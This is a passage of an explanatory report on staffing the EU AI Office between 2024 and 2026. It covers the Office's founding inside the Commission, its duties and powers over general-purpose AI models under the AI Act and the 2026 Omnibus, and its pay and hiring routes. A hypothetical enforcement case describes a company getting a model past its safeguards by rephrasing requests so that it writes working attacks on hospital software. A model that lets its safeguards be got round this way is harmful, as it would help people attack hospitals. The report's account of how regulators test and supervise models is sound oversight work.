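# Staffing the EU AI Office to oversee general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2026

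## What is the EU AI Office, and why was it created inside the Commission?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, in the European Union. The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, runs spending programmes and, in a few fields such as competition, investigates and fines companies itself. The AI Office is a directorate, a group of units under one director, within DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy.

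The Office's work rests on the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Companies that offer general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce those duties, including with fines, since August 2026. The Office therefore had a fixed time in which to find people who could judge the work of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. How it could hire them depended in part on what kind of body it was. The European Parliament had wanted a body with its own staff and budget, but the Commission built the Office out of one of its existing directorates.

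### Models, providers and systemic risk

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and what people use them for. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk: banned practices such as social scoring, high-risk uses such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, limited-risk uses, and minimal-risk uses. A large language model fits badly into this scheme because it has no single use. The same model can sort CVs, write code or help a teenager with homework, depending on what someone builds on it. Legislators therefore gave such models their own chapter, Chapter V.

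Under the legal definition, which the European Commission reproduces as *Article 3* on its help site for companies, a general-purpose AI model must be capable of performing a wide range of distinct tasks competently and of being built into many different products. A model that a company uses only for research or prototyping does not count until the company puts it on the market.

A provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company is a provider even if it gives its model away for download. Its location doesn't matter, so a Californian or Chinese lab becomes a provider by making its model available in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that ships a model only inside its own chatbot has generally also placed that model on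 the market.

Some of these models carry systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. A systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. It can spread at scale through products built on the model, and it has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's guidance names four such risks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026): AI that helps someone carry out a biological attack, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking, and large-scale manipulation of people.

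Since "most advanced" is a relative standard, legislators added a number. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. This threshold makes the first sorting easy, but the Office still needs judgement because the underlying definition moves with the technology. Someone there has to know what the best models can do at any given time, which requires technical as well as legal knowledge.

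### One supervisor for the models

National authorities police most AI systems, much as they police toys or machinery. But Article 88 of the European Union's AI Act, *Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust that work to the AI Office. A national authority that needs help with a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but it can't open its own case against the provider under Chapter V.

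The practical argument for central supervision is that one model ends up in products in all 27 member states, and 27 authorities would otherwise each need scarce, expensive specialists to examine it. In 2023, while the law was under negotiation, the Washington think tank Brookings compared two ways of organising supervision within a member state in *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*. A country could have a single national AI authority, or many existing regulators that each cover their own sector. Brookings judged the single authority more likely to hire talent and build expertise, but it would be further from the regulators who already know a sector such as finance or medicine. The comparison was about national authorities, but the reasoning seems to apply even more strongly at EU level, because a general-purpose model isn't tied to one sector and losing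 sector knowledge therefore matters less.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act and changed the division of supervision between the two levels. The AI Office now also alone supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group, such as a lab's own chatbot, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office gained these responsibilities a few days before its powers over models began.

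### The agency that Parliament wanted

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it planned for a European AI Board to coordinate national authorities. In 2023 the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who led its work on the Act suggested replacing the Board with an AI Office. The Office would have been just short of a full EU agency, with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*. It would have been independent, but accountable to Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

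Parliament adopted a version of this as its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. According to Mondaq's *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Office would act "in full independence" under a management board with seats for the member states, the Commission, the EU's data protection supervisor, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

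Negotiators largely agreed that enforcement needed some central element. Objections to an agency were mostly about cost. Conservative MEPs had resisted the idea on budgetary grounds, and some member states had also resisted it, Competition Policy International noted in *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*. By November 2023, Parliament was discussing a compromise in which an AI Office would oversee enforcement while EU countries carried out its tasks, according to IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023).

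The body that MEPs wanted was mainly a coordinator, meant to support and advise national authorities and the Commission, notably in cross-border cases. Today's Office is less independent than Parliament asked for, but it has direct powers over model providers, which were not central to the earlier plan.

Legislators reached a political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. Less than seven weeks later, the Commission founded the Office by adopting the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). It was unclear until late how much autonomy the Office would have. Citing a leaked draft, Digital Watch reported in *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* that it was uncertain whether the Office would have its own political objectives or serve as an extension of the unit already responsible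 for the AI Act.

The adopted text is close to the second option. The Office is "part of the administrative structure" of DG CONNECT and follows that department's annual management plan. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's Financial Regulation, despite its name. That term refers to certain administrative bodies that serve the institutions. The AI Act goes further by treating every reference to the "AI Office" as a reference to the Commission, so in law the Office is not a separate body.

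### What the choice gave and what it cost

The clearest advantage of creating the Office inside the Commission was that it saved time. The Commission could set up a directorate by its own decision, and it did so "as a matter of urgency" so that preparation could begin before the AI Act became law. The Decision took effect on 21 February 2024. According to the European Sources Online chronology, Parliament formally approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force in August, and a body created by it could not have started before then. The directorate had a little over 17 months between its founding and the first duties for providers of general-purpose models. An agency would have had twelve months at most, and would have needed some of that time to find a building and a director.

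The Commission also already had staff and money available. Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that the Office was "a restructuring of an existing unit", and its head, Lucilla Sioli, was already the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. At launch, the Commission planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80, so about 60 were already in place. Their colleagues in DG CONNECT had relevant experience from helping to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the founding Decision, the AI Office is to coordinate its cases with enforcement of that law and work with the Commission's own centre for examining algorithms.

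The same Decision, in its article on financing, gives the Office no separate budget line, although the leaked draft had reportedly included one. Officials were to come from existing DG CONNECT staff, "in the light of budgetary constraints". To pay contract staff, the Commission would redirect administrative money from the Digital Europe Programme, a fund that supports digital technology. The Office's operating costs would come from that programme's AI budget. Each new evaluator would therefore compete for funding with DG CONNECT's other plans.

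The AI Office hired under the Commission's ordinary staff rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed the Office's trouble in building its team on low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. A separate agency would have faced at least some of these problems, because EU agencies hire under much the same rules, but it might have been able to offer some staff longer contracts. According to *Make a Difference*, the Commission's 2025 vacancy notice for the AI Office, contract agents, whom the Commission hires for a fixed term, can usually stay for up to six years, though some posts in agencies and certain other bodies can come with indefinite contracts. A specialist who joins a directorate as a contract agent generally can't expect an indefinite contract.

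Political direction is harder to weigh. The AI Office investigates and helps to prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them, and it also conducts trade policy with the countries where most of the supervised companies have their headquarters. When the enforcement powers began, the Associated Press noted in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) that recent EU fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump. The founding Decision also gives the Office the task of speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI and supporting European competitiveness, so one director is responsible for both promoting the industry and policing it. An independent agency would have put some distance between cases and the Commissioners, but under Parliament's plan national governments would have steered it through its board, and some of them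 have domestic AI companies to protect.

Legislators returned to the question of resources in the 2026 Omnibus. They added a paragraph to Article 64 of the AI Act that entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither passage changes the EU's budgetary procedure. They give the Office a stronger argument for its next budget request, but it still has no budget line of its own.

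### Five units, two of which supervise models

The Office got its working structure on 16 June 2024, when DG CONNECT's former Directorate A became five units, A.1 to A.5, according to a summary the law firm CMS published at the time. Two of these units matter most for general-purpose models.

The AI Safety unit, A.3, evaluates the most capable models and, as EUbusiness reported at the launch, identifies their systemic risks. The Regulation and Compliance unit, A.2, drafts guidelines and implementing rules, contributes to investigations and sanctions, and shares enforcement of the rules for general-purpose AI with A.3.

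Even A.2 spends many working hours on matters other than general-purpose models. According to the 2025 vacancy notice, it provides the secretariat for the AI Board (which survived the negotiations as an advisory body of member states), runs a help desk for companies, follows the writing of technical standards and coordinates the Office's own staff and finances. The notice advertised a post leading work on high-risk systems and regulated products.

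The remaining units mostly promote AI. Excellence in AI and Robotics (A.1) supports research and development. AI Innovation and Policy Coordination (A.4) coordinates innovation policy. AI for Societal Good (A.5) works on applications such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. The office gained a sixth unit, for health and life sciences, around mid-2025. The European Commission's public profile of the directorate, *European AI Office*, also lists a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs.

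The Office's total headcount is therefore a poor measure of its supervisory strength. In 2026 the Commission told an MEP that just over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff worked in the AI Safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Including the part of unit A.2 that deals with models would raise the figure somewhat, but a large share of the staff do not supervise model providers.

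### The dates that matter

- 24 January 2024: the Commission adopts the Decision that establishes the AI Office. It takes effect on 21 February.
- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force. Most of its rules do not apply yet.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin. The Commission cannot yet enforce them with fines.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin. National authorities start enforcing other parts of the Act on the same day, as reported in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).
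- 2 August 2027: the deadline, under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, for providers to bring models into line if they had placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

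## What do the general-purpose AI rules require the Office to do?

The AI Act places its duties on companies, but nearly every duty also gives the AI Office something to read, test or answer. Some of this work comes to the Office unrequested, such as a lab's report of a serious incident. The rest starts only when the Office requests a document or opens a case. The law mostly uses the word "may" for these steps, so an understaffed Office could stay within the law by asking for very little. A small number of cases could therefore mean either that companies comply or that the Office has not had time to check.

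### What every provider owes

According to a European Commission fact page for companies, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the Office has to keep track of more companies than the few famous labs.

The European Commission's official copy of *Article 53* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. One is to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. Providers hand this over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks, so the Office has no files to review until it requests them. A lawyer can then check the documentation against the minimum contents in Annex XI of the Act, but an engineer is needed to judge whether the account of the training is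 believable.

National authorities can have the Office obtain information from a provider for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a national investigation of a high-risk system stalls because the authority can't get information about the underlying model, the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, one of the few fixed deadlines the Act sets for it.

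Providers must also give "downstream" companies, which build their own products on the model, enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. The Office doesn't routinely receive this information and will often learn of gaps from complaints. Article 89 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), lets a downstream company complain about a provider if it sets out the facts and the provisions at issue. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days before the Commission's powers began, explains how to complain. The Office needs staff who can read each complaint and tell a possible breach from a commercial dispute.

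The remaining two duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the opt-outs of rightsholders who don't want their work mined for data. A copyright lawyer can assess the written policy, but checking whether the company's web crawler follows it takes technical work. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what it trained the model on, using the AI Office's template. Because the summary is public, publishers and authors can do part of the checking and send the Office what they find.

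Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and the summary.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by relying on the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission has to assess. Overseeing a non-signatory probably takes the Office more hours, because staff have to work out whether the company's own method is adequate before they check whether the company follows it.

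### What the most advanced models add

Providers have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the Act, they can argue that a model above the 10^25 threshold does not carry such risk, and Office staff have to assess the argument. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold, so it has to judge how well computing power still predicts what a model can do.

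Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Office staff who review the results therefore need to know the state of the art too. If a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may be harmless, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. The summary of results can look much the same in both cases.

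The provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. Reviewing that work requires knowledge of the specific risk. A specialist in software attacks can judge a safeguard against hacking but is of limited help with one against misuse in biology.

Providers also have to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Office can't schedule these reports, and if a model is still causing harm, someone needs to read the report promptly, even on a weekend. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists cybersecurity protection as the remaining duty. A security specialist has to judge whether an outsider or an employee could steal the model.

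As with the duties for all providers, the company can use the Code or offer another method for the Commission to assess.

### From asking to ordering

The most basic power the Commission gained in August 2026 is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation a provider already has to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider should send, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request.

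The Office can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can request access through an API, the interface that lets one program use another, or other means, including source code.

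A later regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets out how extensive that access can be. It can include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may also specify speed and capacity, so that a provider can't formally comply with a connection too slow for testing. These powers are strong, but they are of little use without staff who know how to work with model weights. The regulation was published on 21 July and entered into force on 10 August, so the Office had its powers for eight days before the detailed rules for using them applied.

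Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request.

The wording of the Commission's powers makes evaluators important. The power to order compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets out the duties for the most dangerous models. The Commission can order mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Read literally, this means it can't order a lab to fix a dangerous model merely because the lab's paperwork is poor. It can still fine the lab for breaching Article 55, and the text doesn't require an evaluation before withdrawal, but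 ordering a fix ordinarily requires someone to evaluate the model first.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis for Lawfare, describes the three powers as designed to escalate in sequence. A cautious regulator would use them that way, but the law does not always require it. The Office can investigate a systemic risk without first showing that its information requests were insufficient. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement.

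### Dialogue and binding commitments

The Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting information, access or measures. Before an access request, the Office can use the dialogue to ask about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. Inviting a provider to a dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

It differs from the "technical compliance dialogues" that the Office has held with labs since 2025. The European Commission's FAQ for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these informal talks "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue and perhaps intensify. Formal powers are for cases where talking isn't enough. Relying on informal talks may reduce the need for lawyers, but the Office still needs technical staff who understand the test results under discussion.

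During a structured dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk can end a case early by committing to mitigate the risk. The Commission may make the commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The arrangement is attractive for a small office because it avoids years of litigation, but it postpones some of the work, because someone has to check that the provider keeps its commitment.

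### How much the Commission can fine

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or withholds access for an evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for any of these is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

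Christoph also reports a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access. This is wrong for general-purpose models. The penalty table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists those figures under Article 99(5), which covers incorrect information supplied to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products before sale. If the maximum were lower, a lab would have a reason to hide a serious breach by refusing access and paying the smaller fine. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusing access as for the breach itself.

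### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in Lisbon builds a coding assistant on a large lab's newest model. Its engineers find that they can get the model to write working attacks on hospital software by rephrasing a few requests, although the lab's documentation describes safeguards against this. The company complains to the Commission.

A case manager registers the complaint, checks that it contains what Article 89 requires and protects the company's confidential information. A lawyer works out which duty the complaint concerns, here probably the duty to mitigate systemic risks. The lawyer also checks when the model went on the market, since providers have longer to make older models comply. Meanwhile, an evaluator can try the same requests on the public version of the model without using any legal powers.

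If the attacks work, the Office will probably raise them in a technical compliance dialogue. The lab may reply that its own tests found little added danger because the same code is easy to find online. An evaluator with a background in cybersecurity then has to decide whether that is true, in a conversation with people who know the model far better.

If the answer doesn't convince the Office, the evaluator and the lawyer draft a request for information together. The evaluator knows which test logs to ask for and how to recognize a selective answer. The lawyer makes sure the request is specific and has a defensible purpose, because the lab may later challenge it. Someone then has to read all the documents the lab sends.

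Suppose the logs show that the lab tested the safeguard only against simple requests. The Office wants to run its own tests on the model and consults the AI Board. The Board advises and coordinates, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), so the Office doesn't need its consent. The Commission then adopts a decision specifying the access it wants. An engineer has to write the technical part of that decision, because a lab is unlikely to offer access that the decision doesn't specify.

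The security specialist is hardest to replace when the Office prepares to test a lab's model. The Office may be about to connect to one of the world's most valuable pieces of software, and a leak would seriously harm both the lab and the Office. The specialist has to secure the testing environment and check the security arrangements of any outside experts. The Commission can also require the lab to turn off logging that would let the lab watch the tests, and someone has to confirm that the lab has done so.

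The evaluators then run the tests and find that the safeguard fails often. In a structured dialogue about measures, the lab offers a stronger filter and stricter checks on users who ask for attack code. The evaluators test the filter, and the lawyer turns the offer into written commitments precise enough for the Commission to recognise a later breach. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and can end the case, although it can reopen proceedings if the lab doesn't respect them.

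If the lab offers nothing useful, the Commission can request mitigation measures and open proceedings for a fine. Lawyers and case managers then take on more of the work. The Commission sends the lab its preliminary findings and must give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The lab is also entitled to see the Commission's file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see unredacted documents under strict terms, while the lab itself gets versions with other companies' secrets removed. Case managers have to sort out what is confidential, handle objections and keep to the time limits. The evaluators still have work to do, since the lab will probably use much of its reply to challenge their tests.

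If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings, but it must first hear the Lisbon company if the company's complaint led to the proceedings. Otherwise the lawyers have to show intent or negligence and propose an amount that reflects the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission decides on the fine, and the lab can then challenge it in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

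The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. An evaluator hired as a contract agent may reach the usual six-year limit before a judge asks about the tests, so the records have to be good enough for a successor to defend.

### What the AI Omnibus added

The Omnibus kept the Office's powers over general-purpose models and expanded its separate task of supervising AI systems. That task now covers most of the labs' own products and the AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

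The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, already allowed the Office to supervise a system when the same provider had developed the model. The Omnibus extended this to other companies in the provider's group and made the Office solely responsible. This change matters for staffing because national authorities can no longer step in when the Office is busy. They can ask the Office to look into a suspected infringement, and according to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

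The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists two sets of rules that the Office enforces for these systems from 2 August 2026: the bans on harmful practices, and the transparency rules, under which chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine. New bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December. Checking a chatbot's labels is simpler than testing a model for dangerous abilities, but there may be far more products to check. A Council of the European Union document describes the Commission's original proposal as centralising oversight of "a large number of AI systems".

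The Omnibus also gave the Office powers over AI systems that it lacks over models. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, a copy of one of the new provisions, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments* sets out the penalties. The lower ceiling that Christoph reported does apply to systems, but only for false or incomplete information. A company that defies a formal decision demanding information faces the higher ceiling of 3% or €15 million.

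| | General-purpose models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | AI systems under the Office (Articles 75 to 75c) |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company premises | No express power | Yes, in the EU |
| Ordering a company to keep data | No express power | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million, for banned practices |
| Fine for false information | Up to 3% or €15 million | Up to 1% or €7.5 million |
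| Daily penalties for delay | Mentioned in Article 101, but no express power to impose them | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Recovering the cost of supervision | No express power | Yes, where the company broke the rules |

Somewhat oddly, the Office can send inspectors to a lab's Dublin branch to investigate its chatbot, but has no express power to do so for the model inside it, even though the risks that most worried legislators would come from the model. The wider powers also require different staff, such as inspectors who know how to search an office and preserve evidence.

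### What it delayed, and the net effect

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

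The delay helps national authorities most, because they supervise most high-risk systems. It gives the Office more time to help write guidance, but the Omnibus set new deadlines for some of that guidance in August and September 2027. The Omnibus also removed a few small tasks, including approving codes of practice through a formal legal act.

The Omnibus gave the Office new work on high-risk systems within its remit, but the delay postpones it. Providers of these systems will report serious incidents to the Office instead of a national authority. If a system needs an outside check before sale, the Office will be responsible for the check, but the Commission must have a notified body carry it out, and the provider pays.

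Other provisions also reduce the burden on the Office. National authorities can carry out inspections for it, and the assessment of AI in very large platforms starts from the risk reports and audits the platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act. The Office can also recover its costs, including staff costs, from companies that break the rules on AI systems. But it can bill them only after doing the work, so this money can't pay for the first team of inspectors.

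The Office's net workload therefore rose. In May 2026, while the Omnibus was still being negotiated, Christoph expected the new responsibilities to worsen the Office's shortage of resources. Under the adopted text, the Office took on the bans and transparency rules for its new systems in August 2026, and the high-risk work will start to reach it in December 2027.

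## How does the Commission hire AI specialists, and why has it been slow?

The AI Office needs evaluators, security specialists and lawyers for the work that the AI Act and the Omnibus gave it. Unlike an AI lab, it must hire them under EU staff rules, which date from a 1962 regulation and determine who may apply, at what grade they start and how long they can stay. In October 2026, after enforcement had begun, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work on the Act. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is one of the critics himself.

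### Four ways in

The Commission recruits permanent officials through competitions. EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, tests candidates for all the institutions and puts those who pass on a reserve list. Successful candidates must still find a post, by applying for one or waiting for an institution to approach them.

In autumn 2026 EPSO opened such a competition to experienced AI specialists. The Dutch foreign ministry's notice, *ICT selectieprocedure (AD8) voor AI en cybersecurity experts bij de EU* (2026), gives the terms. The list has 240 places for AI and 254 for cybersecurity. Applicants need at least six years of relevant experience with a master's degree, seven with a bachelor's, or nine if they studied an unrelated subject. They take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, a multiple-choice test on their field and a written test. Those who then get a post are hired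 permanently and start at about €8,900 a month before tax.

For a mid-career specialist this is a much better offer than a one-year contract, but it came late. Applications closed on 13 October 2026, ten weeks after the enforcement powers began, and the tests were still to come. The list serves every EU institution, and some of the jobs involve building AI tools for them, so the AI Office can expect only a share of the 240.

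A temporary agent is paid on the same administrator scale but holds the post for a limited time. When the Commission sought a temporary agent as legal team leader in unit A.2, it first advertised the post internally and to the other EU institutions, and told people on reserve lists about it (European Commission, 2025). Under Article 29 of the EU's Staff Regulations, existing officials and people on those lists have priority, and the Commission can recruit an outsider only if none of them is the best fit for the job.

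An external candidate who is selected normally starts at AD5, the lowest administrator grade. The Commission can raise this to AD6 or AD7 for reasons that include the candidate's experience and the labour market for that profile. It can offer AD8 only under "very exceptional circumstances". The team leader post required five years of legal experience, including four in charge of a team, even though the person hired might start at AD5. The first contract lasts one to three years, and the Commission can extend it once, by up to two years.

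AI specialists may start at a higher grade in future. If EPSO has announced or planned a competition in the same field, the entry grade follows that competition. Otherwise, it is AD5. If later notices keep this wording, the 2026 competition could make AD8 the usual starting grade.

The Commission's calls for technology specialists in 2024 and 2026 both offered contract agent posts. EU law classes these as contracts for "auxiliary tasks", although the work includes testing frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it up to the usual six-year limit. Candidates must be EU citizens, know one EU language thoroughly and know a second well enough for the job. They must also pass EPSO CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice test for contract agents. The call lists no priority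 for existing officials, so this route should be simpler than the one for temporary agents.

Seconded national experts come on loan from their own administrations. In May 2024, a head of unit in the Commission's human resources department asked the member states' ambassadors for 20 of them: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists (Charalambous, 2024). Each secondment would last one year and could be extended to up to four. The Commission accepted only applications sent through the Permanent Representations, the member states' embassies to the EU, so an expert needed a government's backing. Six technology specialists would not supply much of the Office's technical staff.

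### An applicant in March 2024

On 14 March 2024, the University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024) carried the Commission's announcement that the Office was hiring technology specialists. They would evaluate models, investigate providers and help with the Code of Practice. Applications were due by noon on 27 March, thirteen days later.

Besides completing the application form, she must register in EPSO's database, according to the conditions published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Future of Life Institute website. She does this by applying for at least one of EPSO's standing profiles for contract agents in Function Group IV, the highest of the four groups. She doesn't have to pass the CAST test yet.

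The engineer then waits for a post to come up. When one does, DG CONNECT searches the database for the best matches and may invite them to the test, an interview or both. The 2026 call uses the same procedure and states that neither invitation commits the Commission to an offer, so the engineer could prepare for a general selection test, pass it and still have no job.

The Commission planned interviews for late spring and tentatively expected the first recruits to start from autumn 2024. The Future of Life Institute gave a longer interview period, from late spring to autumn. If things go well, the engineer starts on 1 October, six months after the deadline. If her interview is not until October, she may start in the new year.

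Her first contract runs for one year. Under the 2025 notice, all new staff serve nine months of probation. Hers ends in July 2025, a month before the duties for model providers begin, and her contract expires two months after they begin unless the Commission extends it. The Commission opened recruitment early enough for her to be in place by August 2025, but if she had dropped out in the summer of 2024, a replacement from a new call would have had little time to learn the job before the duties began.

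The wait was no shorter two years later. The 2026 call closed on 8 September and offered about 40 posts during 2027, so successful applicants will start roughly four to sixteen months after the deadline. Tests and interviews take up only part of that time. The posts also depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, so applicants with other offers have to decide without knowing whether the job will exist.

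### Pay

Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in any member state and almost any other sector, but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave the Commission little room to attract people from private companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it is also a government body and recruits many of the same kinds of people. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers and engineers, lists its technical pay. Its *Delivery Manager- AI & Future of Work Unit* advertises a post on an ordinary civil service salary, without the extra technical pay. The AI Office's pay figures are examples that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2024 call. They are for someone who moves to Brussels and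 lives with a partner.

| Post | Published pay | Before or after tax |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office contract agent, two years' experience | About €4,180 a month | After |
| AI Office contract agent, more than five years' experience | About €4,670 a month | After |
| The same experienced agent with two children under six | About €6,170 a month | After |
| EU official from the 2026 AI competition | From about €8,900 a month | Before |
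| UK institute, delivery manager | £54,415 to £64,995 a year | Before |
| UK institute, lowest technical level in the advert | £65,000 to £75,000 a year | Before |
| UK institute, highest technical level | £145,000 a year | Before |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | Can exceed $1 million a year | Before |

A contract agent with more than five years' experience takes home €490 a month more than one with two years, while having two small children adds €1,500. This pay structure makes sense for a civil service that wants to help families move to Brussels, but it does little to attract specialists whose market value rises steeply with experience.

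The UK institute avoids the problem by adding a technical allowance to the civil service salary. At the highest level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. After British income tax, the pay gap between Brussels and London is probably small for junior staff, but it widens with seniority.

Neither employer pays close to what a leading lab does. Even £145,000 is a small fraction of a seven-figure package, yet the institute had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. Some people accept lower pay because they want to do the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies, a computer scientist who attacks the safeguards of AI models for the institute. After studying at Harvard, Davies chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco. Low pay surely deters some candidates from joining the Office, especially senior ones,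 but the British experience suggests that a government can build a technical team without matching the labs' pay.

The EU could also pay more within its existing scales. A starting salary of €8,900 a month is about €107,000 a year, comparable with mid-level salaries at the UK institute. But the Commission chose to hire its technology specialists as contract agents, whose separate pay scale limited what it could offer them.

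### Months instead of weeks

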